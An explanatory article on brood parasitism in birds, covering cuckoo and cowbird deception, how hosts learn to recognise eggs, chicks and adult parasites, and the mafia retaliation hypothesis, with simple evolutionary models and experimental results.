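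When researchers painted over the yellow wing patches of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chicks with black, the chicks got less food. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reports that the patches do not look much like mouths to the researchers, but that the nests are fairly dark. In *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo* (2005), Tanaka and colleagues describe host parents trying to put food onto a patch instead of into the chick's mouth. This is direct evidence of mimicry, because it shows that hosts sometimes mistake the patch for a mouth. The painting experiment involved only about six chicks, so it is better evidence of how the patches work than of how much food they bring in.

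### Why learning to recognise chicks can backfire

These feeding rules do not explain why hosts accept a foreign chick at all. In 1993 Arnon Lotem proposed that hosts of ejecting parasites do better to accept any chick in their nest than to learn what their own look like, because they could misimprint on a parasite's chick, just as they could on its egg.

A simplified version of his argument compares a warbler that accepts every chick with one that learns what the chicks in its first nest look like and rejects any that look different in later nests. Let *p* be the chance that a nest contains a cuckoo, *n* the number of later nests, and *r* the share of a brood that a warbler saves by rejecting a cuckoo chick.

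The learner's first nest contains its own chicks with probability 1 − *p*. It then learns correctly and benefits whenever a cuckoo turns up in a later nest. Measured in broods, its average gain is

*p*(1 − *p*) × *n* × *r*.

With probability *p*, the first nest contains a cuckoo, which is soon the only chick to learn from. The learner will then reject its own young in every later nest without a cuckoo, and lose a whole brood each time. The average loss is

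*p*(1 − *p*) × *n* × 1.

The two expressions differ only in their last term, so learning benefits the host only if *r* is greater than 1. In practice *r* is well below 1, because the cuckoo has already destroyed the host's eggs and rejecting it can only free the parents to nest again sooner. With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 3 and *r* = 0.3, learning gains an average of 0.08 broods and loses 0.27. Changing the level of parasitism does not make learning worthwhile, because the gain and the loss change by the same proportion.

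With eggs, both sides of this calculation differ. A bird whose first clutch contains a cuckoo egg normally sees its own eggs too, so it learns to accept both types. It may keep accepting cuckoo eggs, but it does not start rejecting its own, as it might if an experimenter replaced the whole clutch. The benefit is also larger, because the host can act before the cuckoo hatches. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* estimates that a reed warbler that removes the right egg keeps an average of 2.5 of its usual four eggs. That makes *r* about 0.6, while the loss from misimprinting is close to zero.

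The same reasoning applies to chicks if the parasite grows up beside the host's own young. Hosts can then learn to recognise both kinds of chick, and those that first breed without a parasite will notice an odd chick in a later brood. This should favour parasites whose chicks resemble the host's. African *Vidua* finches fit this prediction, because their chicks share a nest with the host's and match the colours and patterns inside the host chicks' mouths.

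The result also depends on first nests being as likely to contain a cuckoo as later ones. If the chances are *p*₁ for the first nest and *p*₂ for later nests, learning pays when

*r* > *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / [(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂].

If 5% of first nests and 20% of later nests are parasitised, *r* has to be only about 0.21 for learning to benefit the host. Anything that lets a young bird see chicks of its own species before it sees a cuckoo chick could therefore make learning worthwhile.

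Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects more generally that Lotem's model covers only learned recognition. A bird with an inherited idea of what its chicks should look like could not misimprint. In many host species, birds breeding for the first time already reject foreign eggs, which suggests that inherited recognition is possible. Lotem's argument is a good reason for a host not to learn from its first brood, but it does not explain why inborn recognition of chicks has not evolved instead.

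### Hosts that do reject chicks

Tomáš Grim and colleagues reported in 2003 that reed warblers deserted about 15% of the cuckoo chicks in their study. The warblers do not seem to recognise the chick as foreign. Anderson and Hauber (2007), in *A recognition-free mechanism for reliable rejection of brood parasites*, explain that the parents abandon a brood that stays in the nest longer than their own young normally would. Warbler chicks leave after 11 to 14 days, while a cuckoo stays for 17 to 20.

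Grim tested this by changing how long parents had to care for chicks. Some parents rejected warbler chicks too, as expected if they respond to time rather than to the chick's appearance. A time limit carries little risk in natural nests, because a warbler's own chicks leave before it is reached. But it saves the parents only the last part of their effort, since they have already fed the cuckoo for two weeks.

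Some Australian hosts respond much earlier. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens often abandon nests containing a bronze-cuckoo chick, which they seem to detect partly by the structure of its begging calls. They are also suspicious of any lone chick, and often abandon their own if only one egg hatches. According to *Africa – Birds & Birding*, established breeders are better at telling cuckoos from their own lone chicks, and rejection is more common in years with more cuckoos.

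Fairy-wrens breed in groups, and the magazine suggests that this makes an inexperienced bird less likely to imprint on a cuckoo. If young birds see other pairs' chicks before they breed, *p*₁ in the calculation above would be lower than *p*₂. Learning could plausibly benefit hosts in this way, but nobody has shown that the fairy-wrens' ability evolved like this.

Two research teams, each studying a different Australian species of gerygone, a kind of small songbird, filmed the birds picking up live little bronze-cuckoo chicks in their bills and throwing them out of the nest. Mangrove gerygones did this almost immediately after the cuckoo hatched and made no mistakes, though the sample was small. Some large-billed gerygones also threw out chicks of their own. A parent that removes the cuckoo before it ejects its nestmates can save much of the current brood, so *r* is far higher than for a reed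 warbler that gives up after two weeks.

Evidence increasingly suggests that the gerygones truly recognise foreign chicks, meaning that a parent can identify one without having its own chick for comparison, rather than simply removing the odd one out. Hee-Jin Noh and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2018 from experiments on large-billed gerygones. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* reports that the related fan-tailed gerygone of New Caledonia can eject a cuckoo chick before any of its own eggs have hatched. This host's chicks can be dark or bright. The researchers found only bright cuckoo chicks, but these had white down that made them look more like both types. One would expect such close mimicry if parents have long been rejecting chicks that look wrong.

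American coots do learn to recognise chicks. They often lay eggs in each other's nests, and foreign chicks are much more likely to die than the host's own. In an experiment published in 2010, Daizaburo Shizuka and Bruce Lyon found that coots judge later chicks against the ones that hatched first. When the researchers arranged for foreign chicks to hatch first, the parents discriminated against their own. In nature, coots usually add eggs to nests where the owner has already begun laying, so the owner's chicks hatch first. The learning rule works for coots because, unlike a cuckoo's hosts, they nearly always learn from their own chicks.

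### Are parasite chicks too rare?

Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, argues that the most general reason hosts don't reject parasite chicks is that they seldom meet one. Rejecting eggs makes such encounters even rarer. If cuckoos lay in 10% of nests and hosts remove 60% of those eggs, a cuckoo hatches in only 4% of nests. If hosts remove 90%, a cuckoo hatches in 1%. A good defence against eggs therefore weakens selection for a defence against chicks, which extends the rare-enemy effect to the chick stage.

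On this account, hosts should reject chicks mainly where they cannot reject the eggs. This matches what happens in gerygones' dark, domed nests, where the bronze-cuckoo's dark eggs are hard to see, so the parents accept the eggs and throw out the chicks. Dunnocks are harder to explain, because they accept cuckoo eggs that look nothing like their own and still raise the chicks. Perhaps cuckoos have not parasitised dunnocks long enough for chick rejection to evolve, or perhaps parasitism is too rare to favour it, even though dunnocks accept the eggs.

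Rarity and misimprinting can both keep hosts from recognising cuckoo chicks. Where cuckoos are uncommon, selection for any kind of recognition is weak, and hosts that learn from their first brood risk misimprinting, which inborn recognition would avoid. The two explanations make different predictions about experience. If misimprinting is the main obstacle, hosts that recognise chicks should either have inherited the ability or have a safe way to learn it. Researchers would have to follow individual birds from their first nest and control which chicks they raised to find out which is true.

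It is also uncertain how rare chick rejection is. In *Equal rights for chick brood parasites*, Grim (2007) reviewed research on common cuckoos published between 1985 and 2005. Researchers had tested 54 host species with foreign eggs but only five with foreign chicks. Of 16 studies of cuckoo chicks, only two were designed to test whether hosts discriminated against them. A host can throw out an egg within hours, but it may take weeks to desert a chick, or may stop feeding it only after it has left the nest, when most researchers have stopped watching.

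## How hosts learn from neighbours to recognise parasites, and how disguise defeats it

A reed warbler that deserts a cuckoo chick after two weeks has already lost its brood, so it would do much better to stop the cuckoo from laying. When warblers find a cuckoo near the nest, they often fly close to it, rasping and snapping their bills, and sometimes they strike it. Biologists call this mobbing, and many small birds do it to predators as well as parasites.

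At Wicken Fen, Justin Welbergen and Davies found that mobbing reduced the risk of parasitism about fourfold in places where cuckoos could watch from trees and bushes. Pairs that mob may also hide their nests better or differ in other ways, so mobbing may not account for the whole reduction. But mobbing can injure a cuckoo, and other warblers nearby learn from the noise that she is there.

Mobbing can also injure the warblers and expose them to predators, according to the University of Cambridge. A warbler may mistake a sparrowhawk, a small hawk that eats songbirds, for a cuckoo, because the two look rather alike. Mobbing is therefore most worthwhile where cuckoos are common and the warblers can recognise them.

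### Learning by watching

A cuckoo lays its egg and leaves within seconds, so a warbler has little chance to learn from its own experience. Davies and Welbergen (2009), in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, tested whether warblers also learn from their neighbours. After watching neighbours mob a cuckoo, pairs mobbed cuckoos more on their own territory but did not become more aggressive towards parrots, the harmless control. Watching neighbours mob a parrot did not change how they treated either bird.

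The parrot results show that the warblers were not copying every attack they saw. They also make it unlikely that watching mobbing had simply made the birds more excitable. But the warblers may already have recognised cuckoos and learned only that one was nearby.

Australian superb fairy-wrens provide better evidence that birds learn to recognise the parasite itself. In *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*, Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012) showed freeze-dried bronze-cuckoos to groups of fairy-wrens at four sites within 3.5 km of one another. Whole groups attacked the cuckoo and crawled over its cage where parasitism was common, but most groups treated it much like a honeyeater, a harmless local bird, where parasitism was rare. Birds could easily move between the sites, so genetic differences are unlikely to explain the different responses.

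The researchers also tested females in a year without cuckoos. All three that had met cuckoos before gave a distinctive whining call at the model, compared with 2 of the 12 with no known experience. Three birds is a very small sample, but if fairy-wrens only adjusted their mobbing to the current risk, the experienced females should have ignored the model too.

Feeney and Langmore later tested whether fairy-wrens can learn by watching, which this study did not do. Feeney describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Superb fairy-wrens recognise an adult cuckoo … with some help*. They tested 11 young birds that had hatched after the cuckoos migrated in late 2011, before the cuckoos returned the following year. Alone with a model cuckoo, the young birds gave no alarm calls and showed no aggression. One hopped up to the cage and then went to sit on the nest. The researchers then showed the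 model to the whole group, and the experienced members attacked it. When the young birds met the model alone again, they called and mobbed it vigorously.

Their response to a honeyeater did not change over the same three steps, so seeing a model repeatedly was not enough to make them mob it. The older birds had no reason to attack the honeyeater, so the experiment cannot show whether a young fairy-wren would learn to mob a harmless bird if its group did. The parrot test examined this question in reed warblers.

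What warblers learn from neighbours can also affect whether they reject an egg. Thorogood and Davies placed model cuckoos at warblers' own nests, on neighbouring territories, or both, and broadcast mobbing calls beside the neighbours' model. They then painted spots on one of the pair's eggs. The University of Cambridge reports that hearing neighbours mob a cuckoo made warblers more likely to eject the suspect egg only if they had also met a cuckoo at their own nest. In a second experiment, meeting a cuckoo twice at the nest did not have the same effect. Each source of information is unreliable alone, since a cuckoo nearby may never find a particular nest, and a hawk-like bird at the nest may not be a cuckoo.

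### Looking like a hawk

In 2008 Davies and Welbergen tested the cuckoo's resemblance to a hawk on great tits and blue tits, which cuckoos do not normally parasitise. The tits stayed away from garden feeders after seeing a stuffed cuckoo, just as they did after a stuffed sparrowhawk. Stuffed doves had little effect. When the researchers hid the bars on the cuckoo's underside, the tits treated it like a dove. Adding bars to a dove did not make it frightening, so the bars seem to work only on a hawk-like shape.

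The tits have no reason to fear a cuckoo itself, so this is good evidence of mimicry. Hosts are harder to fool. Reed warblers can tell cuckoos from hawks, although in later experiments they were still more reluctant to approach a cuckoo with visible bars. *Reactions of wintering passerines to male calls of the European cuckoo* (Tryjanowski, Golawski and colleagues, 2024) describes mixed results from other species. Some attack cuckoos and hawks equally, while others seem to distinguish them. The disguise can protect a cuckoo without fooling a host completely, because a warbler that hesitates for a few seconds may give her enough time to lay.

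### Why a rare colour form gains

Male common cuckoos are grey, but females may be grey or rufous (reddish brown). In 2012 Thorogood and Davies reported that warblers which had watched neighbours mob a cuckoo of one colour became more aggressive only towards cuckoos of that colour. Thorogood said in a University of Cambridge statement that such specific learning favours alternative disguises.

Suppose, for example, that each pair of warblers sees its neighbours mob two cuckoos before it lays, and learns to recognise whichever forms it sees. If a form makes up a share *s* of female cuckoos, the chance that a pair has seen neither of its neighbours' two mobbings directed at that form is (1 − *s*)². Suppose also that a cuckoo manages to lay at 20% of nests whose owners know her form and 60% of nests whose owners do not. Her average success is then

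0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − *s*)².

| Share of grey females | Share of rufous females | Success of grey | Success of rufous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 52% |
| 70% | 30% | 24% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 70% | 40% | 24% |

As with the rufescent prinia's egg types, the rarer form does better, a pattern biologists call negative frequency dependence. In this example, the two forms end up equally common. Having both also helps cuckoos overall, since an equally mixed population succeeds at 30% of nests, compared with 20% for a population with only one form.

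Real populations do not always settle at equal shares. *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites* estimates from 20 years of records that only about 1% of females in Britain were rufous. In the example, females that rare would succeed at 59% of nests, almost three times as often as grey ones, and would quickly become more common. Either the real advantage is much smaller, or rufous females have a disadvantage that offsets it, such as looking less like a hawk.

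*Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites* also compares experiments in four countries on how hosts treat grey and rufous female cuckoos. In Britain and Slovakia, where rufous females are the minority, hosts were more aggressive to grey ones. In Hungary, where about 60% of females are rufous, hosts were more aggressive to rufous ones. These results fit the idea that rarity protects a cuckoo. The Czech results do not, because hosts there were more aggressive to rufous females even though only about 10% of females are rufous.

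Rufous females may instead mimic kestrels, in which case the disguise should work best where hosts know kestrels. That could explain the Czech result, because kestrels were absent from the study site. But kestrels were present in Hungary, where hosts still attacked rufous models more. Four sites with two host species are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### A false alarm after laying

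A female cuckoo approaches a nest quietly but often gives her loud bubbling call just after laying. Jennifer York and Davies proposed in 2017 that the call distracts the hosts by sounding like a hawk. When they played it near reed warbler nests, the parents became as watchful as when they heard a sparrowhawk. The male's familiar "cuck-oo" had no more effect than a dove's call. The female's call also alarmed tits, which have no reason to fear cuckoos, and this suggests that they mistake it for a hawk's.

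York and Davies then found that warblers that had heard the call were less likely to reject a foreign egg, presumably because they were watching for a hawk instead of inspecting the clutch. The call exploits a response that warblers need, since a parent that ignores a real hawk may die. But not every host confuses the two calls, as the red-backed shrikes described earlier show.

Hosts may also learn from the male cuckoo's call, although it sounds nothing like a hawk. Tryjanowski and colleagues played the call to wintering birds in two regions of Poland. They estimated that host species reacted to it 31% of the time, compared with 5% for a pigeon's call. Species that cuckoos seldom use also reacted more to the cuckoo than to the pigeon, but less often than hosts did. This suggests that some hosts associate the male's call with danger even when they have no eggs to protect. However, the reactions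 were weak and only five host species responded, so the study does not contradict York and Davies's results at warbler nests in summer.

### A harmless disguise

The cuckoo finch, whose eggs mimic those of the tawny-flanked prinia, has the opposite kind of disguise. Females resemble female African weavers of several species, common seed-eating birds that do not threaten prinia nests. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015) compared museum skins and found that female cuckoo finches were closer in colour and pattern to these weavers than to their own nearest relatives, the *Vidua* finches. The resemblance is therefore unlikely to have been inherited from a shared ancestor.

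The researchers then placed models near the nests of 15 pairs of prinias in Zambia. The prinias mobbed the female cuckoo finch as much as the female of one weaver, the southern red bishop. They were much less aggressive to males of either species, which look different from the females. Prinias apparently cannot tell the parasite from the harmless bird, so they attack both.

This suspicion extends to their eggs. At another 51 nests, the team showed the prinias one model and then replaced one of their eggs with another prinia's. The birds rejected an egg at about 58% of nests after seeing a female cuckoo finch and 62.5% after a female bishop, compared with 39% after a male bishop. Each group had only 16 to 18 nests, and the statistical comparison also had to account for how different the eggs looked, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

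The disguise therefore brought the cuckoo finch no measurable benefit at these nests. It did harm the prinias, because two of the 16 pairs that saw a female bishop threw out one of their own eggs. Cuckoo finches try to parasitise at least 19% of prinia nests in the area, so the prinias may still benefit from attacking every similar bird, despite such mistakes. Where parasites are rarer, they should benefit less, and the disguise should work better. Feeney and colleagues suggest that the disguise may also help a female watch nests from a distance, or fool young prinias that have never met a cuckoo finch.

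### A call that many hosts share

Hosts can also get help from other species. Feeney, Kennerley and colleagues (2025), in *Learned use of an innate sound-meaning association in birds*, recorded the calls that hosts from several continents direct at parasites and at predators on the ground. In 21 species, the call they gave to parasites was a distinct whine like the fairy-wrens'. The last common ancestor of these species lived about 53 million years ago.

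In Australia, fairy-wrens gave an average of 459 whining calls during a five-minute presentation of a cuckoo model, and no more than 51 at models of predators or a harmless bird. White-browed scrubwrens, which host a different cuckoo, gave 214 at the cuckoo model and at most 8 at the others. Birds quickly came within two metres of a speaker playing whining calls, but were more cautious when it played ordinary alarm calls.

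The team then exchanged recordings between Australia and China. Birds in both countries generally approached a foreign species' whining call as readily as a local one, although they had never heard the foreign species. This suggests the response is innate, even though young fairy-wrens have to learn when to give the call. The sound resembles the distress calls of captured birds, so hosts may be using a reaction that evolved for another purpose. The listeners can benefit too, because a cuckoo near one nest also threatens others.

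The evidence that birds learn to produce the call comes from fairy-wrens, and the other species may acquire it differently. Some hosts don't use it at all. Great reed warblers had no distinct whining call, and yellow warblers in North America respond to cowbirds with a different "seet" call, which sends females back to sit on their nests. Lawson, Enos and colleagues (2020), in *Heterospecific eavesdropping on an anti-parasitic referential alarm call*, found that red-winged blackbirds also responded to the seet call, as strongly as they did to cowbird chatter.

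### Faster than genes, but dependent on a teacher

Even a useful inherited defence spreads slowly at first. If birds with the defence raise 5% more young than birds without it, the ratio of the first group to the second grows by 5% each generation. The defence then takes about 94 generations to spread from 1% of the population to half. By contrast, fairy-wrens can learn to mob a cuckoo from a single demonstration.

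Hosts can also drop a flexible defence when it is no longer needed. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen rejected eggs less often as cuckoos became rarer. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses*, found that the warblers also mobbed less as parasitism dropped to 1% of nests by 2012. Fairy-wrens seem to keep mobbing after cuckoos disappear, perhaps because bronze-cuckoos are small and look nothing like hawks, so attacking one carries little risk.

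Knowledge of an enemy can also outlast the original encounter. *Social learning and culture in birds* describes American crows that learned to mob people wearing the same masks as those who had trapped some of them. Crows that had never been trapped learned this from others, and the mobbing lasted for at least five years. Social learning can also spread mistakes. In an older experiment, captive blackbirds learned to mob an unfamiliar object after seeing or hearing another blackbird do so, which suggests that some birds are less selective than the reed warblers that ignored attacks on a parrot.

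Young birds are vulnerable until they have had a chance to learn. Langmore and colleagues note that cuckoos parasitise first-time fairy-wren mothers more often than experienced ones, though first-time mothers also have fewer helpers and hide their nests less well. Where cuckoos are new or have long been absent, there may be no experienced bird to learn from. Feeney has asked how the first fairy-wren in a population learns what a cuckoo is. The whining call does not solve this problem, because a bird has to recognise the cuckoo before it can call for help.

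## Cowbirds: inexperienced hosts and retaliation

The brown-headed cowbird lays speckled eggs in the nests of more than 100 kinds of North American songbird, and most of these species accept the eggs. Eastern phoebes, for example, seldom throw out a cowbird's egg, and mimicry cannot explain this because phoebe eggs are white and usually unmarked.

As with cuckoo hosts, biologists usually explain this acceptance by evolutionary lag or by an equilibrium in which rejection does more harm than good. A third explanation is that parasites force acceptance by destroying the nests of hosts that reject their eggs.

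### Rothstein's plaster eggs

A cowbird egg that the nest's owners throw out at once leaves no trace, so counting cowbird eggs in wild nests is a poor way to find out which birds reject them. Rothstein (1975), in *An Experimental and Teleonomic Investigation of Avian Brood Parasitism*, therefore added the eggs himself. Between 1966 and 1971 he tested 640 nests of 43 species, mostly with plaster eggs painted like a cowbird's. He usually took out one of the host's eggs at the same time, as a cowbird does. If the added egg was still undamaged in an active nest after five days, he counted it as accepted.

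Gray catbirds rejected the plaster cowbird egg at 50 of 53 nests and eastern kingbirds at all 33, but red-winged blackbirds rejected it at only 3 of 92 nests and phoebes at 3 of 50. Catbirds accepted plaster eggs painted like their own at all five nests where Rothstein tried them, so they were not reacting to the plaster itself. Before this work, biologists knew of only two North American species that regularly rejected cowbird eggs, the catbird and the American robin.

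In *Cowbird Parasitism of the Cedar Waxwing and Its Evolutionary Implications*, Rothstein gives an average rejection rate of 96% for six "rejecter" species and 13.5% for twelve "accepters", with no species between 43% and 87%.

Evolutionary lag could produce this gap. If rejecters raise 5% more young than accepters, rejection takes only about 45 generations to spread from 43% of a population to 87%. A species might accept cowbird eggs for thousands of years before any bird is born with the ability to reject them, then pass through intermediate rejection rates so quickly that biologists are unlikely to see it happen. But the gap would also appear at equilibrium if rejection were clearly worthwhile for some species and clearly harmful for others.

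### New hosts and old ones

Cowbirds once lived mainly on the Great Plains, where they caught insects around bison herds. They spread east as settlers cleared forests and brought in cattle, and later west to the Pacific coast, so they began parasitizing many of their present hosts only recently.

Kirtland's warbler is the best-known example. It nests on the ground among young jack pines, almost entirely in Michigan, where cowbirds probably arrived in the 19th century. By the late 1960s cowbirds were parasitising about 70% of its nests, and the number of singing males fell from about 500 in 1961 to 200 in 1971. Wildlife managers began trapping cowbirds in 1972. Parasitism soon dropped to a few per cent and the warblers raised far more young, although their numbers did not grow much until more young pine forest became available around 1990.

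Kirtland's warblers were losing so many young to cowbirds that almost any workable defence would have helped them. This makes lag more plausible than equilibrium, but one species is not enough to tell whether recent contact explains acceptance in general. Peer and Sealy (2004) compared many hosts in *Correlates of egg rejection in hosts of the Brown-headed Cowbird* and found that the evidence generally supported lag. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* likewise reports that old cowbird hosts reject more strongly than new ones.

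Peer and Sealy also found that some hosts with a long history of cowbirds still accept their eggs. Evolutionary lag can explain these hosts only if the ability to reject is slow to appear, and nobody knows how long that should take. Rothstein said a species might need 500 years or several million to get the right mutations (quoted in Kuznik 1997, *Bullies of the Bird World*). That range is so wide that almost any accepting host could count as an example of lag.

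### Birds with small bills

Equilibrium is most plausible for small hosts. Wasserman, Hersek and colleagues write in *Evolutionary Lag in Cowbird Nestling Recognition by Ovenbirds* that large birds can eject an egg by picking it up in the bill, but small ones may have to pierce it first. Cowbird eggs have unusually thick shells, so a small bird may break its own eggs while trying to pierce the cowbird's. Sievert Rohwer and Carol Spaw proposed in 1988 that this danger explains why species with small bills tend to accept cowbird eggs.

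The damage to a host's own eggs would have to be severe to make accepting the cowbird egg the better choice. Suppose a host has three eggs left after a cowbird visit and would raise an average of 1.5 young if it kept the cowbird egg. Ejecting that egg benefits the host unless the host breaks more than 1.5 of its own eggs on average in the process. The smallest hosts also tend to lose the most young to a cowbird chick, so they have more reason to take the risk.

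Some small birds do eject cowbird eggs. The warbling vireo, cedar waxwing and Baltimore oriole are the three smallest species on Wasserman and colleagues' list of rejecters, and all three can pierce the eggs. Orioles often damage their own eggs in the process. A bird that cannot eject the egg can desert the nest instead, but Rothstein points out that this wastes the work already done and that cowbirds may parasitise the next nest too.

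Some hosts that accept cowbird eggs have bills large enough to remove them. Researchers in Colorado put various objects in the nests of red-winged and yellow-headed blackbirds. The birds threw out objects as large as a cowbird egg if they were not egg-shaped, but accepted eggs of any colour unless the eggs were miniature. So they could have removed a cowbird egg, but apparently did not treat it as foreign. This is much easier to explain by evolutionary lag, the idea that these hosts have not yet evolved a defence.

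Luro and Hauber (2020) suggest that a small bill, or eyesight that cannot tell the eggs apart, can slow the evolution of rejection without making acceptance the host's best choice. North American magpies, like the rattling cisticola, still reject foreign eggs even though they are not parasitized. *Experiments on egg discrimination in two North American corvids* (2004) concludes that the magpies have kept this behavior since they diverged from their Eurasian relatives.

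### An offer the magpies can't refuse

In 1979 Amotz Zahavi, an Israeli biologist, proposed that some hosts accept parasitic eggs because parasites return and destroy the nests of hosts that reject them. His idea became known as the mafia hypothesis. Zahavi told Kuznik that he had disliked the usual account of parasites as cheats, and that threatening the host was "an honest approach".

Manuel Soler and colleagues tested the idea in southern Spain between 1990 and 1992, using magpies and great spotted cuckoos. They removed the cuckoo eggs from 29 parasitised nests and left them in 28 others. Predators completely destroyed 16 of the 29, but only 3 of the 28 controls. Hauber (2014) adds in *Mafia or Farmer* that predators also attacked 20 of 89 nests that cuckoos had never parasitised. The nests that had lost their cuckoo eggs were therefore at greater risk than either of the other groups.

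Soler's team did not keep cuckoos away from any nests, so other predators could have caused some of the losses. Hauber also cites evidence from carrion crows, another host in Spain, that great spotted cuckoo chicks may protect a nest with foul-smelling secretions. If so, removing the parasite could expose the nest to predators even if cuckoos do not retaliate, but this could not explain losses before the eggs hatch. According to Kuznik, researchers looked for similar retaliation by great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan but did not find it.

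### Warblers in nest boxes

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, ran a better-controlled experiment in the flooded forests of southern Illinois. The host was the prothonotary warbler, a small yellow bird that nests in holes and accepts cowbird eggs. They put nest boxes on greased poles, which other predators could hardly climb.

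In earlier years, more than 95% of nests in such boxes had succeeded when the researchers left any cowbird eggs in place. In 2002 they removed the cowbird eggs from 50 nests for a separate study, and only 60% succeeded, so they tested for retaliation over the next four seasons.

The researchers could control whether cowbirds entered a nest by changing the width of its entrance. A 44 mm entrance let in both cowbirds and warblers, while a 32 mm entrance let in only warblers. They followed 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair.

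| Cowbird egg | Cowbirds' access | Nests | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by researchers | Open throughout | 46 | 56% |
| Never laid | Open throughout | 72 | 20% |
| Left in the nest | Open throughout | 32 | 6% |
| Removed by researchers | Closed once incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| Never laid | Closed before the warblers laid | 16 | 0% |

The comparison between the first and fourth groups is the most informative. The researchers removed cowbird eggs from both, but nests were destroyed only where cowbirds could still get in. If something other than cowbirds had been destroying 56% of nests, the chance that all 16 nests closed to cowbirds would survive is about two in a million.

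It is also unlikely that the warblers destroyed their own clutches because they had too few eggs left, since clutches in these two groups were about the same size. Another 17 nests were begun after cowbirds had stopped laying for the season, and none were destroyed, although cowbirds could enter them.

Nests produced 60% fewer young warblers when the researchers removed the cowbird eggs than when they left the eggs in place. This figure covers only one nesting attempt, so it leaves out any young the warblers raised after starting again. The nest boxes may also have been easier for cowbirds to find and revisit than the hidden nests of most hosts.

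### Retaliation or farming?

Cowbirds destroyed some nests where nobody had rejected an egg, as the second row of the table shows. Hoover and Robinson call this farming. A cowbird that finds a clutch too far advanced for its own egg to succeed can destroy the clutch, so that the host starts again and the cowbird has another chance to lay. Cowbirds parasitised 85% of the replacement nests the researchers followed, compared with 36% of other nests begun during the same period.

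Earlier studies had found signs of farming among song sparrows on an island and red-winged blackbirds in meadows. If farming were common everywhere, killing cowbirds should reduce nest losses. Hoover and Robinson report that losses fell in some cowbird-control programmes but did not change in many others.

On a simple view of farming, cowbirds should destroy full clutches that lack a cowbird egg at the same rate whether or not someone has removed one. The difference between 56% and 20% suggests that they also retaliate.

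But cowbirds may find some nests more easily than others. Suppose they destroy every full clutch they find without a cowbird egg. If they revisit 56% of the nests where they have laid and find only 20% of the rest, farming alone would produce the same figures, without any retaliation for the loss of an egg.

Hauber suggests distinguishing retaliation from farming by replacing a cowbird's egg with one from another female. A cowbird that retaliates for the loss of its own egg should still destroy the nest if it recognises the switch, but a farming cowbird should leave any parasitised nest alone.

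### Twenty-two years of juncos

In *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022) looked for retaliation in records of dark-eyed juncos, which are small sparrows. Between 1990 and 2012, biologists at a research station in Virginia had removed cowbird eggs from 116 junco nests and left them in 46. Juncos were more likely to raise young where biologists had removed the eggs, and did about as well there as at the 1,539 nests without cowbird eggs. If cowbirds regularly retaliated, the nests with eggs removed should have done worse.

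The biologists had not removed eggs at random or kept other predators away, so they could have missed occasional retaliation. Turner and colleagues also found six possible cowbird attacks in the notes. A video shows a female cowbird pecking junco nestlings in a nest where no cowbird had laid, which looks more like farming than retaliation.

Juncos also have little to gain by giving in to a threat. Only 5 of the 46 nests where the cowbird egg stayed produced any junco fledglings. An earlier study found much better junco survival in parasitised nests, so survival may vary between places or years. Cowbirds reached the Virginia site only in the 1960s, and the juncos there normally accept cowbird eggs, so retaliation may have had little chance to evolve. The results are good evidence against regular retaliation in this population, but cannot rule it out among warblers or magpies.

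Turner and colleagues point out that robins and catbirds reject cowbird eggs successfully, which would be hard to explain if cowbirds retaliated effectively against every host.

### What the parasite gains

A parasite that destroys a host's nest does not get back the egg the host threw out. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) shows mathematically that retaliation can still spread if hosts change their behaviour afterwards and the same parasite returns.

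In a simplified version of their model, a share *a* of hosts accept the first egg. The rest reject it, but accept a second one if the parasite destroys their nest. A parasite that does not retaliate succeeds with a fraction *a* of its eggs. One that retaliates always succeeds in the end, but needs one egg for a host that accepts at once and two for any other, an average of 2 − *a*. If it lays *N* eggs in a season without retaliating, or *M* eggs if it retaliates, retaliation pays when

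*M* / (2 − *a*) > *a* × *N*.

If watching nests and returning to them reduces the number of eggs a parasite lays by a quarter, retaliation benefits the parasite as long as fewer than half of the hosts accept its egg right away. If hosts always reject, even after losing a nest, the parasite gains nothing by retaliating.

In Abou Chakra and colleagues' model, host and parasite strategies keep cycling. Retaliation spreads when many hosts reject at first, which then favours hosts that accept at once. When most hosts accept at once, parasites no longer need to retaliate, and those that don't retaliate do better. Once the threat of retaliation has faded, hosts benefit from rejecting again.

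### What the host gains by giving in

Whether a threat works also depends on what the host can still raise. Let *k* be the share of a normal brood that it raises alongside the parasite, and *m* the chance that it loses the nest after rejecting the egg. Let *v* be the value of a replacement clutch compared with the first, and *q* the chance that a parasite also lays in the replacement. If the host accepts the second time, giving in at once pays when

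*k* > (1 − *m*) + *m* × *v* × (1 − *q* + *q* × *k*).

The first term on the right covers rejecters that escape punishment, and the second covers those that have to start again. The table uses the warblers' figure of 85% for *q* and illustrative values for *v*.

| Chance of losing the nest (*m*) | Value of replacement clutch (*v*) | Accepting at once pays if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 100% | Never |
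| 56% | 80% | 82% |
| 56% | 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 80% | 38% |

If a replacement clutch is as good as the first, the host should always reject the parasite's egg, because retaliation only forces it to start again. In Hauber's model, which assumes this, acceptance is never the better strategy. But starting again late in the season usually means fewer young, so retaliation can make acceptance worthwhile for hosts that raise most of their brood alongside the parasite. Retaliation cannot have this effect when a common cuckoo chick destroys the whole brood, because *k* is then zero.

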